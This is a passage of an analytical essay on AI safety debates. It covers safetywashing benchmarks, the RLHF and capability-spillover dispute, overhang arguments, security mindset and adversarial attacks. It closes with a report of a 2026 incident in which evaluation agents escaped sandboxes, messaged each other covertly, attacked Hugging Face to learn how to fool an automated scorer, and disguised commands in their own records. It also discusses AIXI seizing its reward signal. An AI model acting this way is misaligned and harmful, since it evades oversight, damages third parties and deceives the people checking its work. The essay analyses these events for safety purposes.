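Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A developer could train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise and announce a safety improvement. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and say it can be unintentional.

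A low or negative correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is useful, because the benchmark may measure something unrelated and unimportant. Strongly negative correlations, like those for sycophancy and weapons knowledge, mean that models scored worse on safety as they became more capable. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers concentrate on problems that scaling up models won't solve by itself, which is a sensible way to use these results.

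*Safetywashing* found that verbal arguments were a poor guide to how safety benchmarks correlate with capability. For example, jailbreak benchmarks and ANLI, an older set of deliberately misleading language questions, both test resistance to adversarial attack. Models' ANLI scores had an 81.5 percent correlation with capability, while the correlations for jailbreak resistance were negative. The paper concludes that researchers should measure the connection instead of arguing about definitions.

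However, Ren and colleagues claim more about scalable oversight than their evidence supports. More capable models unsurprisingly answer more of the hard questions in GPQA and QuALITY correctly, and Ren and colleagues infer that oversight methods which rely on such questions tend to be capabilities work presented as safety research. But oversight experiments usually test whether help from a debater or critic lets a weak judge recognise the right answer. A model's own score on the questions doesn't measure how well that help works.

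### Later models

The closest thing to a repeat is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It compared the models' rankings on each pair of benchmarks rather than building a capability score, and left out eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or nearly uniform results. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released afterwards.

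A test of bias can also be a test of reasoning. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

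On refusal tests, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency merely reflected capability. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks tended to agree if they used the same format, such as multiple choice, and that this mattered more than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Some of the agreement between safety and capability tests may therefore come from their format.

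For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, the correlation between safety and capability scores can depend on how a safety benchmark is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify dangerous conduct in records of other agents' work. Accuracy across dangerous and harmless records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a standard knowledge test, but accuracy on the harmless records alone had a correlation of 0.16.

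The correlations also depended on which models were included, which is a reason to be cautious about citing one from a handful of models. That second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models. Seven models seemed to show a trade-off between clearing harmless records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared across 18 models.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take harmful actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. It measured general ability by models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Ren and colleagues had treated those same ratings as a measure of alignment.

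None of these studies repeats Ren and colleagues' procedure exactly, but they suggest that some safety tests still track capability while others measure something else. They also give little reason to think that safety is one quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, and found that a single underlying trait explained 47 percent of the variation in results and three traits explained 77 percent. The s in the simple test would have to combine several kinds of progress, which people may weigh differently.

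### Why correlation doesn't show spillover

The benchmark studies show that more capable models tend to score higher, or lower, on certain safety tests, but they don't show that safety research made any model more capable. The simplest explanation for these correlations is often computing power. TruthfulQA scores had an 83.1 percent correlation with the computing power used to train the models, so a company that trains a bigger model can expect both its capability and its TruthfulQA score to rise, even if it does no safety research.

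A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still record a pure safety gain. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 percent across language models between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts. A model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly but always claims to be certain has a Brier score, or average squared error, of 0.20. If a researcher teaches it to claim 80 percent confidence instead, the error falls to 0.16 with no change in accuracy. The correlation across models would wrongly suggest that this improvement was mostly about capability.

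A property's correlation with capability can just as easily understate how much research on it speeds up capabilities. Resistance to jailbreaks had a negative correlation with capability, but a company that was afraid to release a model might release it once it had a better defence, and use the revenue to train the next one.

In a better experiment, researchers would apply a safety method to one copy of a model, leave another copy alone, and test both for safety and capability. Ren and colleagues doubt that making this comparison routinely would prevent safetywashing, because developers would be tempted to raise a popular safety score by using a stronger model. But it is the right comparison for measuring the direct effect of one method.

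Even a perfect result would be in benchmark points, while the simple test needs t in years. Converting points to years would require estimating how many companies would adopt the method, how much investment it would attract and how soon others would have found it anyway. If a rival would have published the same method a month later, the project probably brought the deadline forward by a month at most, however large the capability gain.

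## The dispute over RLHF and the case for speeding up AI early

RLHF is the obvious test case for ideas about capability spillover. People who wanted to make AI safe did much of the early work on it, and companies then used it to build the first popular chatbots. Christiano, one of its developers, has defended the work, while Ngo argues that it helped make the phrase "alignment research" meaningless.

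### How RLHF works

RLHF is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't define it. Few people could write a formula for a good backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which looks better. Researchers collect many of these comparisons and use them to train a separate reward model to predict which attempt a person would prefer. They then train the original system to do whatever the reward model scores highly.

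When RLHF is used on a language model, raters compare answers instead of backflips. A model trained only on internet text tends to continue whatever a user types, so it may follow a question with three more questions. RLHF makes it more likely to answer, and in a way that people like. Developers usually begin with a simpler step called supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good human-written answers. Much of the argument about ChatGPT is about whether this simpler step would have been enough.

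The reward model is an imperfect guide to what people want. If developers train too hard against it, the system learns to produce answers that score well but that people dislike.

### From simple agents to ChatGPT

The alignment researchers who developed RLHF wanted it to lead to better methods. Around 2018, Christiano, Irving and their colleague Jan Leike each had a plan for scalable oversight. Irving proposed debate. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which would combine many copies of a model that safely imitates people into a more capable system. Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of the next system. Learning to train a model on human judgements was a natural first step towards all three.

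According to *What just happened?*, engineering soon came to dominate the work. Researchers began by teaching agents simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied RLHF to language models in a series of papers. Meanwhile, Amodei justified building much larger language models at OpenAI partly on the grounds that they would help with alignment. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving supported this, and later recalled that the team had struggled to make models obey instructions and had decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano has told Ngo that he didn't support scaling up GPT-2.

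The RLHF papers led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. A second project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet. Its leader, John Schulman, argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. ChatGPT drew on both projects. A researcher from that period described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and investors soon put many billions of dollars into AI.

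The few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to come from agents in simulated worlds, and the company paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Then Irving moved there and argued that language was enough, since it contains the knowledge of people who have lived in the physical world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF and presented as alignment research. Ngo considers Sparrow important for the later Gemini models.

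Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant, meant to be helpful, honest and harmless, as a "laboratory for alignment". Anthropic's researchers wrote that earlier alignment research had been narrow or speculative because no broadly capable AI existed to study, and that language models had changed this. Ngo objects that the researchers were inventing the assistant to have something to align. In a second paper, Anthropic trained an assistant with RLHF, and in later work on "Constitutional AI" it began to replace the human feedback with feedback from AI models.

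By the end of 2022 all three companies had developed similar chatbots, and people concerned about alignment had done some of the central work at each. Ngo adds that RLHF was supposed to lead to better methods, which mostly never came. That is too harsh, since researchers are still testing one of them, debate, but RLHF has affected products far more than any of its intended successors.

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

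In his 2023 defence, Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised learning on good dialogues. If he is right, ChatGPT involved very little capability spillover, even though it is the most famous example of it.

Ngo finds this defence suspect and credits Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, with explaining why. Ngo's own main evidence is InstructGPT. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. RLHF seemed to improve answers more than making the model over a hundred times larger did. Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and Ngo thinks he should at least have discussed this result when he assessed the effects of RLHF.

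Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, pointed out that InstructGPT had probably overfitted, because OpenAI had trained it on judgements from the same kind of raters who evaluated it. The result therefore probably overstates how much other people would prefer its answers. Ngo at first said this hardly changed his point, but later conceded in a comment that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

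The other weakness is that the comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF. Christiano claims that supervised training would have done nearly as well as RLHF, so the result counts against him only if the larger model had already had supervised training. The sentence Ngo quotes from OpenAI mentions only GPT-3. Ngo himself adds, citing a figure in the paper, that this was a fine-tuned version. If the comparison was with ordinary GPT-3, it measured the combined benefit of supervised training and RLHF.

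Ngo's other examples have the same problem. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said that raw language models "were not that compelling to talk to" and that a real chatbot needed RLHF. But he was comparing RLHF with no further training. Ngo also cites Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine. He says it had no RLHF and behaved erratically, which suggests that RLHF made ChatGPT easier to use. But Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways too, and its behaviour did not keep people from noticing it.

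RLHF probably made ChatGPT better, since the people who built these systems kept choosing to use RLHF. No one knows how much less successful a purely supervised ChatGPT would have been, because nobody released one alongside the original to see which the public preferred.

RLHF has a better defence, which doesn't assume that it had little effect. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, argues in a comment on *What just happened?* that researchers should study simple methods before complicated ones. On this view, research on debate needed RLHF as a baseline. Debate experiments, like RLHF, use human judgements, so if debate produced a more honest model, nobody could tell whether the debating had helped without knowing what those judgements achieve by themselves.

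An early RLHF paper impressed even Yudkowsky, who thinks little of most alignment research. The researchers used human feedback to train models to summarise text, and measured how far they could push the training before the summaries got worse. Yudkowsky was pleased that they had foreseen this failure and then measured it. When a commenter reminded Ngo of this, he said it moved him a little towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that only looked bad in hindsight.

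Marks's argument supports RLHF experiments, but it doesn't require three companies to build chatbots. Researchers could have kept to small models for both a baseline for debate and Yudkowsky's favourite result. Once Amodei and others decided that alignment research needed the strongest models available, each experiment also became a step towards a product.

Irving has since left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He still thought the benefits outweighed the harms in many cases, but he had found the arguments for this uncomfortable to live with day to day.

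### Ngo's argument about the label

The history matters to Ngo because of what he thinks it did to the idea of alignment research. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers working under the banner of alignment did a great deal to make AI more capable.
2. They justified this work with predictions about its indirect effects, and such predictions are flexible enough to support almost anything.
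3. The label "alignment research" therefore no longer shows that a piece of work is good for the world.

The history above strongly supports the first claim, at least if the claim means that these researchers contributed a lot. Whether AI would have advanced more slowly without them is a separate question.

Ngo explains the second claim with a chain of justifications. Some research tries to solve the hard parts of alignment directly, as Christiano's theoretical work on iterated amplification did. Other work, such as RLHF, is supposed to make that research possible, and scaling up GPT-3 was supposed to make work like RLHF possible. Each link can sound reasonable, but a person can end up building the world's most powerful model for the sake of alignment research that never happens. Ngo thinks the community lost track of how far along the chain it had gone.

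Some of the justifications were also hard to reconcile. Several people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, so speeding up language models would be good for safety. Researchers at all three companies then scaled up language models and added reinforcement learning. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But a person could reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error, and worry much less about a model that learns mainly from human writing and then gets a little reinforcement learning. Marks still thinks language models were the safer route.

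Ngo thinks that people were rationalising, and that their desire for impact, money, prestige and closeness to power led them to favour whichever scenarios suited them. He says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he can't tell which of Anthropic's researchers were sincere. He has withdrawn one of his charges. He had cited the publication of OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, as proof that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even work that directly sped up AI. Commenters replied that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

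The justifications were not quite too flexible to fail. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team at the time remembers telling everyone involved that the honesty argument for WebGPT was obviously a bad one. People could evaluate it, and at least one person did. The project went ahead anyway, which suggests that the trouble lay as much in how little such objections counted as in the difficulty of prediction. (Ngo proposes standards of conduct that would make people state their reasons in advance.)

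He still considers alignment a real and extremely important problem, and thinks that most progress on it comes from people close to the alignment community. He rejects only promoting the field as a whole and trusting its consensus about which research will help. The history supports him on this, because if WebGPT could pass as alignment research, a donor who gives money to "alignment research" without looking further can't know what she is funding. But the history doesn't show that any particular project is harmful, and it gives her no reason to stop funding the good ones.

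### The case for speeding up early

Christiano also argued, more surprisingly, that speeding up AI early can make it safer. His argument depends on the idea of an overhang, a stock of unused inputs that could allow a sudden jump in capabilities later. The inputs might be computing power, money or easy improvements that nobody has made yet.

He applied the idea to RLHF. Without RLHF, he argued, people would underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be slower now but more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He made a similar case for language-model agents. If few people invest in them now, the easy improvements will pile up like "dry tinder" until the incentives grow and everyone rushes in. He also thought it would be significantly better if the training run for the first transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a world that is spending little can increase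 its spending very quickly.

A commenter on *What just happened?* states the argument more exactly. Everyone agrees that early work brings dangerous AI closer, but the claim is that AI will then pass more slowly through each level of capability, because it will reach that level when the world has less computing power. The slower pace matters most at the levels just below dangerous AI, where safety research is likely to be most productive and governments can see what they are dealing with.

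A toy model shows when speeding up AI early works. Suppose AI's capability is 0 today, a critical stage begins at 10, and AI becomes able to overpower humanity at 20. Better hardware adds 1 point a year. Easy improvements can add another 10 points in total, and people can make them at a rate of 4 points a year whenever they choose. Safety researchers make 1 unit of progress a year before the critical stage and 5 units a year during it.

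If nobody makes the easy improvements for ten years, hardware progress alone brings AI to the critical stage in year 10. Everyone then rushes to work on AI, capability rises by 5 points a year, and the stage ends in two years. If people start making the easy improvements today, AI reaches the critical stage in year 2. The easy improvements run out six months later, and hardware progress alone takes until year 10 to complete the stage.

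| What happens | Critical stage | Length | Total safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wait until year 10 | Years 10 to 12 | 2 years | 20 units |
| People start now and hardware growth stays the same | Years 2 to 10 | 8 years | 42 units |
| People start now and hardware growth triples once the easy improvements run out | Years 2 to 5 | 3 years | 17 units |
| People start now and the easy improvements never run out | Years 2 to 4 | 2 years | 12 units |

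In the second row, speeding up AI early takes away only two years and more than doubles the safety progress. In the third, AI's early success attracts money for chips, and the advantage disappears. The critical stage is still a year longer than if people had waited, but researchers lose eight quieter years before it. The extra year would make up for that loss only if they were more than eight times as productive during the critical stage as before it. In the last row, people lose eight years and gain nothing in return.

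The overhang argument therefore works only if there is at least one important input that early progress neither replaces nor increases, and if safety work goes much better near the end. A project that uses up easy improvements might well gain time if hardware keeps growing at its own pace, but it probably won't if it leads people to build more data centres.

### Ngo's reply

Ngo's main objection is that people pick the input they want to speed up and then assume that another input will set the limit. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limit is always whatever nobody in AI safety has yet found a reason to speed up. Christiano defended speeding up investment, public understanding and work on AI agents, while Sam Altman defended faster progress in algorithms. Some people in AI governance have worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, and others have considered starting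 a Europe-wide AI project. Each of them plans for the case in the second row of the table, but their combined efforts produce the case in the last row.

This is a strong objection to how people have used the argument, but it doesn't refute the argument itself. If one input really is fixed, speeding up the others can still lengthen the critical stage.

Hardware was the best candidate for a fixed input, but it now looks like a poor one. Ngo cites a finding that investment in AI accounted for 39 percent of real economic growth in the United States during the first nine months of 2025. He also recalls that Altman argued faster algorithms would relieve an overhang of computing power. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, though Altman may have changed his plans. Either way, more chip factories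 would have rebuilt the overhang and undone the benefit Altman had claimed for faster algorithms.

Some commenters still defend the argument. One thinks chip manufacturers are already working at capacity, so more money won't bring more chips any sooner. Another thinks the race to build hardware would have started anyway, and that a later start would have made it faster, with only MIRI and a few friends thinking about alignment in the meantime. If so, waiting would have led to a steeper rise and a shorter critical stage.

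A further dispute concerns a software-only singularity, in which AI systems learn to improve their own software rapidly without needing more hardware. Ngo doesn't expect one. But several AI safety researchers take the idea seriously, and he thinks they can no longer justify past work as a way to use up spare hardware, since hardware would not be what held AI back. A commenter replied that self-improvement would still be slower with fewer chips, so an earlier start would help. Another answered that the timing now looks about as bad as possible, because self-improvement seems likely to begin just as spending on hardware is rising most steeply.

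The overhang argument has lost some supporters, so RLHF needs another justification. Marks, who agrees with Christiano about the value of RLHF as a baseline, thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. Another commenter, who used to find them extremely convincing, now doubts that delaying the AI boom by four years would have made later progress much faster.

### What would have happened anyway

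Marks accepts much of Ngo's history. He says he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano and should change course if those choices made things worse, but he doesn't think Ngo has shown that they did. AI systems could be much harder to manage than they are. They could be far more inclined to cause havoc, fail to write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor, or be useless for investigating AI behaviour and other work that is hard to grade. Marks thinks safety research and the choice of language models deserve some of the credit.

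Ngo replies that many things have indeed gone better than expected, but that most of them were luck. He declines to estimate what the world would be like without this research, because he doesn't think anyone can do so reliably. This leaves a gap in his argument, because saying that people achieved the opposite of their goal means comparing what happened with some alternative. One commenter argued that the natural alternative is a world in which those people had done nothing, and thought the safety community had helped by this measure, since alignment would be further behind without it. Others compared the community with what it might have been. If everyone who joined Anthropic to build models had worked on alignment instead, alignment would probably be further ahead at today's level of capability.

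Both comparisons could be true. The first helps to judge whether the field should have existed, and the second helps to judge whether its members chose well. Ngo needs the second, because he says his real complaint is about the quality of people's reasoning.

People who advance AI capabilities often defend their choice by saying that someone else would have done the same work. Some evidence supports this. Google and Facebook had large AI laboratories that would have carried on regardless. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, says that in early 2023 his group saw that language models were limited by having no space to write down intermediate thoughts. The group also had ideas for making the models better agents, but published none of this because it would have advanced capabilities. Developers have since built models that reason at length before they answer anyway.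 Kulveit's group got almost no credit for withholding its ideas, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

The problem with this defence is that in 2022 the "someone else" was often another safety researcher. Suppose three safety-minded teams are ready to release a chatbot, one in January, one in April and one in July, and the first company without safety-minded staff would be ready thirty months after the January team. The January team can truthfully say that it brought chatbots forward by only three months, and the other two that they made no difference. Yet together the teams brought chatbots forward by thirty months. For this reason, Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT a colossal failure of coordination, and the criticism holds even if nobody involved was rationalising.

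According to Amodei, Anthropic had a usable version of its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out, but chose not to release it. Ngo gives the company credit for this. OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the public got a chatbot anyway. A company that waits on its own gives up its lead and may delay very little.

One commenter guessed that the safety community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most, and offered this as a reason not to worry too much. That is a large number by the test s > r × t, because the community would have to have produced more than two to four years' worth of extra safety progress to make up for it. It may have done so, since it created much of the field, but nobody has a good estimate of either the speedup or the extra progress.

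A more forgiving explanation of the record is that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak. Drawing attention to AGI was also bound to inspire some people to build it. A reader who made this argument to Ngo doubted that the outcome showed any mistake, since there may have been no available path with a much better ratio of alignment to capabilities. Marks thinks it is basically inevitable that progress on alignment will help companies sell AI. These points largely excuse RLHF, but they are a weaker defense of the decision to scale up GPT-3, which safety-minded people could have left to others.

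Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objects to Ngo's contrast between the companies and MIRI. Ngo admires MIRI for withholding research that might have advanced capabilities. But Dai points out that MIRI planned for years to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" itself, with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. He argues that a donor who gave MIRI more money in 2016 would have been paying for this plan, although by then MIRI was moving towards the less ambitious aim of building an AI for one limited task.

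Ngo accepts that MIRI was trying to build AGI, but replies that its plan at least failed gracefully. MIRI meant to work out a theory of intelligent agents before building anything, so when the theory proved too hard, it had built nothing dangerous. That is an advantage over OpenAI's approach of building first and learning from the result. It is less convincing as evidence that MIRI had better judgement than OpenAI, because MIRI never got close enough to a powerful system to have to decide whether to build it.

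## Security mindset and whether an AI system should be treated as an adversary

MIRI's plan to finish a theory before building anything fits a common attitude in computer security, where experts assume a new design is flawed until many skilled people have tried and failed to break it. Yudkowsky has long urged AI researchers to assume the same about their own plans. His critics think habits learned from fighting intruders lead to wrong predictions about neural networks.

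### Ordinary paranoia and better designs

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes security mindset as thinking about "how things can be made to fail". One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought it would be a better idea to paint his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

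In two dialogues from 2017, Yudkowsky distinguished security mindset from "ordinary paranoia". An ordinary paranoid imagines attacks and adds a defence against each one. Someone with security mindset looks for a design whose safety depends on very few assumptions, and then examines those assumptions closely.

Suppose a website keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief stealing the file and encrypts it, which works unless the thief also steals the key. A better design stores only scrambled versions of the passwords, which are impractical to unscramble. When a user logs in, the site scrambles what they typed and checks for a match. The passwords' safety no longer depends on keeping a file or a key secret, although a thief who has the file can still guess weak passwords.

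*Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has professionally attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, describes a client that relied on ordinary paranoia. The tester reported the same flaw in the client's software every year, because the client kept writing filters against the latest attack instead of correcting the underlying mistake. The essay still recommends keeping lists of known attacks, since the software industry needed many examples of this flaw before people understood how to fix it properly. It also admits that better designs are hard to find. After many years, the tester could eliminate only about 80 percent of web vulnerabilities at the source, partly by taking dangerous tools away from programmers.

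### Chance and search

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a reference site Yudkowsky helped to create, argues for applying these habits to AI. It grants that the comparison is imperfect, because an AI system won't be an adversary if everything goes right. But a powerful system will search hard for ways to achieve whatever goal its designers gave it, and it may find one they overlooked.

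One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general AI, which requires more computation than any real computer can perform. AIXI does whatever will maximize its reward signal. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal and use it to train AIXI to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get even more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would be working as designed if it did this, because it is designed only to maximize reward.

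The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that a system rewarded for compressing its observations would take up science and art, because both reveal patterns. Arbital replies that the system would do much better by creating helpers that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key. Each string would look random until the key was revealed, and would then compress to almost nothing. Schmidhuber stopped looking once he had found a pleasant way to earn the reward, but a strong optimiser would keep searching for ways to earn more.

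Treating an AI system as an adversary makes AI safety more like designing a cipher than building a bridge. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up, while a cryptographer needs one that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. A cipher that has survived every attack so far may still be broken by the next one.

Some arithmetic shows why rare flaws matter more when something is searching for them. If a fraction p of inputs makes a system fail, the chance that n independent random tries include at least one failure is

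1 − (1 − p)^n

If one input in 10,000 causes failure, 10,000 tries have about a 63 percent chance of finding a failure. If engineers make failures ten times rarer, the chance falls to about 10 percent. But if the searcher then tries 100,000 inputs, the chance rises back to about 63 percent.

Patching has the same limitation. If every flaw is equally easy to hit, fixing nine out of ten makes failures ten times rarer, but a searcher can cancel the gain by trying ten times as often. A design that removes the whole class of flaws reduces the chance of hitting one to zero, however many times the searcher tries.

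Real searchers also learn where to look. If each try is 100 times more likely than a random one to hit the original one-in-10,000 flaw, a searcher needs only 100 tries to have the same 63 percent chance of finding it.

Rare failures are usually tolerable. If a payroll program miscalculates one payslip in 10,000, someone complains and an engineer fixes it. Rare failures are alarming only when a single one could do lasting damage, or when something searching for flaws can exploit one before anyone repairs it.

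### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, objects that the training process is not an adversary. A burglar plans how to beat a lock, but the mathematics that governs how an AI system learns doesn't plan against anyone. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would, and that security mindset would then be appropriate. But alignment researchers are mostly trying to avoid creating such a system, and he sees no reason to treat that task as adversarial.

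He also thinks researchers have made enormous progress on it. People worry that a model will follow its instructions literally without doing what was intended. Pope argues that large pretrained models do this less because they start with better assumptions about what people mean. He cites a study of the language model RoBERTa. When the training examples fitted both a rule of grammar and a superficial pattern, models pretrained on more text were more likely to learn the rule.

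One reply is that training, even if it isn't an opponent, is a search through a vast number of possible models for one that scores well. People choose the data and the scoring, so before training starts they need to ask whether they would want whatever scores best, which is the question Hay asked about AIXI. Those who make this reply usually think that aligned AI is a narrow target and that most choices of data and scoring will miss it. Pope thinks the target is much easier to hit, and most of the practical disagreement comes from this difference.

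The arithmetic supports the reply, since it doesn't require the searcher to have intentions. Reinforcement learning tries many behaviours and strengthens those that score well, so if the model stumbles on a behaviour that exploits a flaw in the scoring, training will strengthen that behaviour too. Pope's distinction still has practical consequences. A training process doesn't study a repaired scoring system the way a burglar studies a new lock, so an engineer who fixes a flaw in the scoring has a better chance of making lasting progress.

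His rule is hard to follow, though, because a misaligned system might behave well in tests, so its developer wouldn't know that the rule applied. It would be safer to apply security mindset to any trained model with access to powerful tools, even if no one has shown that it is misaligned.

### Random damage and deliberate attack

Another objection is that neural networks are much less fragile than ordinary software. Deleting some of a language model's parameters at random usually makes little difference, while changing a single bit in a program can crash it. Developers can also double a model's size and expect it to improve, but nobody would double a rocket's fuel in flight. Critics argue that if computer security were a good guide to AI, a chatbot's many small errors would have made it useless.

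This shows that neural networks tolerate random damage, but not that they tolerate damage chosen by an attacker. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives an example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk he gave to alignment researchers in about 2024. An image classifier correctly labelled a picture of a tabby cat with 88 percent confidence. After an attacker made changes too small for a person to notice, the classifier was 99 percent confident that the picture showed guacamole.

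Researchers spent ten years trying to prevent this, and by Carlini's count wrote more than 9,000 papers. They had an advantage that most security researchers lack, because the procedure that trains a classifier can also find its weaknesses automatically, by adjusting the picture to increase errors instead of adjusting the model to reduce them. Yet most of the defences that Carlini examined failed. One had just appeared at a leading security conference, and its classifier correctly identified about 92 percent of ordinary pictures. Carlini changed one character in the code for the test attack, and accuracy under attack fell to 5 percent.

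On a standard set of small images, the best defences' accuracy under attack rose steadily until 2020 and then levelled off. A simple projection of the earlier trend would have put it at about 90 percent by the time of the talk.

Carlini suspects the field set itself too hard a problem by assuming that the attacker could inspect the whole model and alter any pixel. Text gives an attacker fewer options than images do, so language models may be easier to defend. But he thinks their defences are harder to check. He could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he knew of nobody who could do the same for a language model. It is also unclear how to define success, because there is no formula for whether an answer explains how to build a bomb.

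Critics can reply that a jailbreak shows what a person can make a model do, while misalignment concerns what the model does without such pressure. Carlini answers that attacking a model is a good way to estimate its worst-case behavior. If someone who is trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model is unlikely to start by accident. Withstanding strong attacks is therefore a good reason to trust a model, but a model that gives way to a determined attacker may still never deceive anyone on its own.

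Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without first solving his, which is to build a model that no input can fool. His field's record suggests that they will fail if making AI safe requires such a model. A developer might do better to assume that the model will sometimes go wrong and limit the damage it can do.

### Failures that nobody has demonstrated

Critics also say that security mindset rewards people for inventing dangers. Experts look foolish if they dismiss a failure that later happens, but they will probably suffer no embarrassment for warning of one that never does, because everyone will have forgotten the warning in three years. They therefore protect their reputations best by listing everything that could conceivably go wrong.

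Computer security deals with this by giving credit only to people who demonstrate an attack. Some critics think AI safety has adopted the suspicion without this requirement. One critic cites the theory that a goal-seeking process could arise inside a model during training and protect itself from further changes. Someone produced a version of this in a very simple system, but the effect disappeared or was fading in a more realistic test. According to the critic, the first result got much more attention than the second.

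Defenders answer that waiting for a full demonstration could be disastrous. Today's systems may fail harmlessly only because they are weak, and the first convincing failure of a strong one might kill people. *Security Mindset* similarly argues that the software industry came to understand break-ins by studying thousands of real ones, but alignment researchers may not survive the first serious failure of an AI system.

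Arbital's answer is better because it keeps a standard of proof. It recommends asking self-described AI safety experts which flaws they have found in proposed solutions, and whether they have shown this ability in some area where flaws can be decisively demonstrated. Hay's point about AIXI meets this standard, unlike a vague story about a future system, because anyone who understands the design can check it.

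The objection was stronger in 2023, when few people had seen a commercial AI system get around its restrictions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Critics can no longer say that the whole category of danger is imaginary, though they can still fairly ask for evidence of each new one.

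### The Hugging Face incident

The largest of these incidents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an AI agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents.

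Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a service meant for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gaining control of some of its servers and copying private data. Around 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

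Many of the agents had exercises they couldn't complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these accounted for 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the message board.

METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. At first they seemed to be stealing answers, and OpenAI's technical report still describes them as looking for solutions online. But within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. They had also read the paper about ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

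An agent trying only to get answers can stop once it has them. These agents had the answers and went on to attack what they took to be the check on their conduct. They also researched ways to falsify their own records, and about 7 percent of the records METR examined contained entries in which an agent had disguised the command it was running. All the cases METR found were small tests. The agents' written reasoning about this concerned the automated scorer, and METR found no case in which an agent aimed to deceive people.

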